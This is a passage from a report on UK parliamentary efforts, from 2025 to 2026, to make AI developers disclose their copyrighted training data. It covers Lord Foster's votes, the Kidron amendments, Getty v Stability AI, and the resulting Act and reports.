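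Foster had even less to offer on where copying takes place. He asked developers for details of works and crawlers, but not for where they had made or stored their copies. Even if they disclosed this, British law would still not cover copying done in Virginia. Clement-Jones wanted the Kidron amendments to cover any developer that marketed its product in Britain, wherever it had gathered its data, which comes closer to answering Camrose.

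Camrose proposed a digital watermark that crawlers everywhere would recognise. It might notify owners when somebody used their work, and perhaps collect royalties automatically. He admitted that the standard would be pointless unless other countries observed it, so it would depend on much the same international cooperation that he had just said was lacking.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

That June, the High Court heard a case that depended on where an AI model had been trained. Getty Images, which licenses photographs to newspapers and other businesses, had sued Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty said Stability had taken millions of pictures from its websites without consent and used them for training.

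Shortly before closing submissions, Getty abandoned that part of its claim because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. In her judgment of 4 November in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, Smith (2025) declined to consider the issues Getty had dropped, so she did not decide whether a company that trains a model in Britain needs a licence.

Getty's second copyright argument was that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy". A business can break British law by importing an infringing copy if it knows or has reason to believe that the article is one. The term can include an article made abroad, if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model qualified because the training would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in Britain, though Getty did not say that the model contained copies of its photographs.

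The judge rejected this, finding that by the end of training the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Getty had not argued otherwise. Jeremy Silver had told the committee something similar in 2023, but the finding concerned one image generator, and an LLM that can recite long passages from a novel might lead to a different result. Getty won a limited victory over trade marks because some generated images carried its watermarks.

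The case neither confirms nor refutes Foster's view of copying done in Britain, but he was too confident about the law as a whole. In December, Smith (2025) gave Getty permission to appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* on the meaning of "infringing copy", an issue that no court had previously considered in relation to an AI model. She said "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on the question.

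Getty's experience supports Foster's point about the cost of justice. The judge noted that the company had pursued its abandoned claims "at vast expense", and few photographers could afford to do the same. But a list of works would not have saved the training claim, which failed because of where the copying happened. If Stability had been required to disclose the location, Getty could have learned much earlier that it had no British case on training, and saved its money for its American case. Travers Smith reported that after the judgment Getty urged governments, including Britain's, to introduce stronger transparency rules.

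The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026. If Getty wins, a developer that trains a model abroad could still face a copyright claim for bringing it into Britain, which would remove much of Camrose's worry about location. The appeal will leave other questions open, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. It cannot settle whether training in Britain needs a licence, because Getty gave up that claim at the trial. The judge had the court's order record this so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on it.

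## The transparency amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill

The Data (Use and Access) Bill covered matters such as digital identity checks and a register of underground pipes and cables. Baroness Kidron tried to use it to make AI developers disclose their training data. Foster voted with her in four of the five Lords divisions on her amendments between January and June 2025. He did not move any of the amendments and does not appear to have spoken in the debates on the Bill.

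### The votes

| Version | Lords | Foster | Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clauses | Passed 28 January, 145–126 | For | Removed in committee |
| Amendment 49B | Passed 12 May, 272–125 | Not listed | Rejected 14 May, 294–168 |
| Amendment 49D | Passed 19 May, 289–118 | For | Rejected 22 May, 195–124 |
| Amendment 49F | Passed 2 June, 242–116 | For | Rejected 3 June, 317–185 |
| 49F again | Insisted on 4 June, 221–116 | For | Rejected again, with concessions |
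| Government's compromise | Accepted 11 June | – | Proposed by ministers |

UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists Foster among the peers who backed Kidron on 28 January, which confirms what he told the House two days later. He is on neither side's list for 12 May, when the Foster who voted was Baroness Foster of Oxton, a Conservative. He argued for the same cause three days later, so there is little reason to think he had changed his mind.

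Most of the increase in support between January and May came from Conservatives. According to UK Parliament, 22 Conservatives voted with Kidron in January and 156 did on 12 May, while the number of Liberal Democrats went from 54 to 53. One of the 156 was Viscount Camrose, who had warned against unenforceable laws in Foster's January debate.

The Commons figure for 14 May is the sum of the party totals in TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025), and the official count may be a few votes higher. The later Commons figures come from Beyond the Vote (2025) and Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025).

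### From a duty to disclose to a draft bill

In January, peers voted on a minor amendment that would have required the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, to report on enforcing the new rules. The main clauses went into the Bill alongside it. They required ministers to make regulations for anyone who ran a crawler or a general-purpose AI model with links to Britain. Developers would have had to disclose the works they had used and the web addresses they had copied from. Crawler operators would have had to disclose who ran each crawler, what it was for and who received the data, and to use separate crawlers for search and for training.

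The most ambitious clause would have made these companies comply with British copyright law wherever they copied material. That would have closed the gap that later ended Getty's claim about training, although a British court might have struggled to enforce a judgment against a company with no assets in Britain. None of Kidron's later versions contained this rule.

After a Commons committee removed the clauses, Kidron proposed Amendment 49B, which still covered any AI service with a significant number of British users but concentrated on disclosure. Ministers would have had 12 months from the passing of the Act to put draft regulations before Parliament. The regulations would have required developers to publish information about the text and data they had used, including material that a model looks up while answering a question, and to give copyright owners a way to identify each of their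 works.

Under 49B, developers would also have had to name their crawlers and state each one's purpose and the company responsible for it. The regulations would have had to provide for fines and could have set lighter rules for small companies. This was close to what Foster had asked for in January, although it would not have banned removing rights reservations from files. It is also the only version without a vote from him.

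Ministers removed 49B citing "financial privilege", according to *AI and copyright* by the law firm BCLP. The Commons claims the final say on public spending. When it rejects an amendment on that ground, the Lords by convention does not send the same one back. Peers can propose a different one, which helps to explain why Kidron kept redrafting hers.

Her next attempt, 49D, would have given ministers six months to bring forward regulations after the government finished a report on copyright and AI that it had already promised. The text published by UK Parliament would have required developers to give copyright owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" about which of their works the developers had used and how they had obtained them. It dropped the earlier duty to name crawlers and made enforcement optional.

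The Commons objected that 49D would cost public money. It would have cost something, since officials would have had to write the regulations and someone might have had to enforce them. But financial privilege did not stop MPs from accepting it. When they debated 49D on 22 May, the chair told them that the House would waive its privilege if they agreed to the amendment, as Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) records. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, asked them to reject it, and they did.

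Kidron then proposed 49F, which placed duties on the government and none directly on developers. Within three months of the government's report, the Secretary of State would have had to tell the Commons how much copyright infringement was involved in making AI models, in Britain and overseas, and what harm it did. On the same day, the government would have had to publish a draft bill on transparency for committees in both Houses to examine. Ministers could have published the draft without ever introducing it as a bill.

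In some ways the draft bill had to be tougher than 49D. According to UK Parliament, it had to provide for enforcement and make developers identify any outside companies that had supplied their data. A developer that bought a dataset of pirated books would have had to name the supplier, even if its own crawlers had never visited a pirate site. But in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*, Kidron described 49F as a "just in case" and said the government should have backed 49D.

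### Foster and the American report

On 15 May, the day after MPs rejected 49B, ministers answered questions in the Lords about AI and creative content. Foster cited a report on AI training that the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, had just released. He quoted its finding that the copying "threatens significant potential harm" to the market for copyrighted works, and its view that an opt-out is inconsistent with the principle of consent. If the minister would not listen to Kidron and other peers, he asked, would she "at least listen to our US partners?"

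Baroness Twycross replied, "I am listening; I just do not agree", according to Parallel Parliament. She said the government wanted to get the rules right and would look at all of the more than 11,500 responses to its consultation. She did not discuss the American report.

Foster's quotations were accurate but selective. The report, *Generative AI Training*, concluded that some training would count as fair use and some would not. A researcher who trains a model to analyse novels, without letting it reproduce them, has a strong case, while a company that copies novels from pirate sites and sells a model that writes competing books has a weak one, especially if it could have bought a licence. The Office also recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now, which is in tension with the duties Foster was voting for.

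The passage on opt-outs supports Foster less than it seems to, because the Office was discussing uses that require the owner's consent. If an American court decides that training is fair use in a particular case, the developer needs no consent and the owner has no right to opt out. The British plan would have been better for the owner in that case. Foster knew the difference between the two systems, as he had welcomed the decision in 2011 to keep fair use out of Britain.

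Presenting the report as the American government's view was also an exaggeration. The Office had released it as a pre-publication version, and the Trump administration dismissed the Office's director, Shira Perlmutter, the next day.

### The case against the amendments

On 2 June, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, who took the Bill through the Lords for the government, made the fullest case for waiting. Ministers were still reading the consultation responses and setting up technical working groups. She asked what they should tell people who had sent in detailed views if Parliament had already written the outcome into law. She also said disclosure was only one part of the problem, and she wanted a solution that covered technical standards and worked for both industries.

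This was a good objection to the January clauses and to 49B, which set timetables without regard to the government's own. It was weaker against 49D, under which the time limit would have started only after the report. Even so, 49D would have obliged ministers to require disclosure regardless of the report's conclusions, although they could have chosen, within limits, how much detail to ask for.

Kidron answered that the people who had responded would be "very happy" if the government acted at once. The government's later analysis mostly supports her, since the majority of respondents wanted developers to disclose their sources. Many had used template letters supplied by campaigns, so the total is poor evidence of how the wider public felt. It is still relevant to Jones's argument, which had appealed to the respondents themselves.

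Kidron also reminded Jones that in January 2024, when Labour was in opposition and Kidron was trying to amend a different bill, Jones had hoped for "long-overdue copyright protection". By June 2025 the government was promising legislation "as soon as possible" without giving a date.

Holding up the Bill would also delay its other measures. Jones pointed to new offences for making intimate deepfakes and to powers that would help coroners preserve a dead child's online data for the family. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer, told the House on 19 May that the Bill had to become law quickly because he was worried about "data adequacy", the European Union's finding that British privacy law is good enough for personal data to flow freely from Europe. He did not believe that the Bill as it stood actively harmed creators.

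Knight nevertheless voted for 49D that day. He said creators had stopped trusting ministers because the consultation had "preferred the wrong option", and he wanted to give Kyle another chance to reassure them, according to Parallel Parliament's debate text. On 4 June he voted with the government but told the House that ministers had handled the issue "appallingly". Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a crossbench composer, replied that nobody was trying to defeat the Bill, since Kidron had already called this her last stand, according to Parallel Parliament. Peers gave way a week later, so the final insistence caused little delay.

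The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to disclosure itself and claimed that making developers list every work would restrict access to data. This is plausible, because authors who see their books on a list can demand payment, and a cautious developer might avoid using works whose ownership it cannot establish. Small companies would probably avoid the most, since they have the fewest lawyers. But Kidron wanted part of this effect, because a developer that has to pay for a novel will have less access to it than one that takes it without asking. The claim is strongest for material whose owners cannot be found or would not mind its use.

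It also applies more to 49B, which includes a mechanism for finding every individual work, than to 49D, which is worded more loosely. Kidron told the Lords that she had spent five hours discussing the technical side with creators and AI companies. She said they found many possible solutions and agreed that the technology would follow once the incentives changed. She did not say which companies took part or what any of the solutions would cost.

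### What the Act requires

On 2 June Jones offered three concessions. The government would publish its report and an economic impact assessment within nine months. The report would also cover enforcement and AI systems developed abroad. Ministers would give Parliament a progress report after six months if they had not finished. Kidron welcomed the concessions but called them small changes that did "not add up to a real change", and complained that nobody had mentioned them to her before the debate.

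Ministers put the concessions into the Bill. On 11 June Berkeley tried one last time to add something on transparency. Lord Freyberg supported the attempt, calling it "modest" but "a line in the sand" (quoted in Parallel Parliament). The minister promised that the government's plan would help copyright holders through transparency, enforcement and payment, but would not prejudge future legislation. The Lords accepted the government's version, and the Bill became law on 19 June.

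The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 does not require AI developers to disclose their training data, and its copyright provisions place duties on ministers. Section 135 requires an economic assessment of the four options in the December 2024 consultation. Section 136 requires a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI, covering access to data, transparency, technical standards, licensing and enforcement. Ministers had nine months from the day the Act passed to publish both (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). They made the promised progress statement on 15 December 2025, according to DLA Piper (2026).

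### The reports of March 2026

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its own report a few days before the government's. Foster had left the committee two years earlier, so the report's conclusions can't be attributed to him. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the committee thought copyright law was sound but hard to enforce, because developers disclosed too little about how they trained their models. The committee asked ministers to rule out a copyright exception with an opt-out and to make transparency a legal requirement.

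The committee wanted commercial developers to be able to make some disclosures confidentially to a regulator. This would protect a company that regards its choice of data as a trade secret. But Foster had wanted a photographer to be able to search for her own pictures, and if the list were confidential she would have to rely on the regulator to do it. The committee also pointed to Apertus, a Swiss language model, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute in America, whose training data outsiders can inspect. They are good evidence that developers can open up their data, but weaker evidence that the largest companies could do so without losing anything, since neither model is a leading commercial product.

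The government published its report on 18 March 2026, the Act's deadline. Ministers dropped their preference for the opt-out, which most respondents had rejected. Creators thought it impractical, while some developers complained that it would still be stricter than the rules in other countries. The government agreed that more transparency would help owners assert their rights, but proposed only to work with industry on "best practice" and to watch how disclosure rules worked abroad. It also would not intervene in licensing for now.

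Foster had asked ministers in February 2025 to abandon the opt-out plan, and they had now done so. It would be hard to credit him personally, given the thousands of hostile responses and the repeated defeats in the Lords. The government had moved very little on disclosure. Developers face no penalty for ignoring a best-practice guide, which was also the weakness of the voluntary code that collapsed in 2024.

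The impact assessment did not fill the gap that Foster had complained about in January 2025 either. The UK government illustrated the likely costs and benefits of each option and listed where it needed more evidence. Ministers admitted that they did not know how far changing copyright law would attract AI investment to Britain, or how a broad exception would affect the market for licences. That uncertainty is a fair reason not to introduce an exception, but a less convincing reason to delay disclosure, because disclosure would help show what developers use and what they pay for, which is part of the missing evidence.

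### A new government and no disclosure law

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new administration disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had led on the Bill. Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that peers used an urgent question to ask what would happen to AI and science policy. Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to sit in the Cabinet. The announcement did not mention intellectual property, according to the headline of World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*. By September, Narayan (2026) was writing to MPs from the Cabinet Office.

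Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyrighted works they used, in enough detail for creators to find their own. It passed 10,000 signatures, which obliges the government to reply. On 27 August a different department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, replied for the new government. It said it was still considering what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. That work would inform whether the government should have any role, including through a statutory duty. Jones had given peers much the same answer 14 months earlier.

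In October, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, asked the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, which minister and department now led on AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked when the government would publish its review of how creators can control their work online, which is supposed to cover best practice on transparency.

As of December 2026, no British law requires AI developers to disclose which works they have trained on. Since his last vote for 49F, Foster appears to have said little in public about training data. His later questions about AI have mainly concerned facial recognition.
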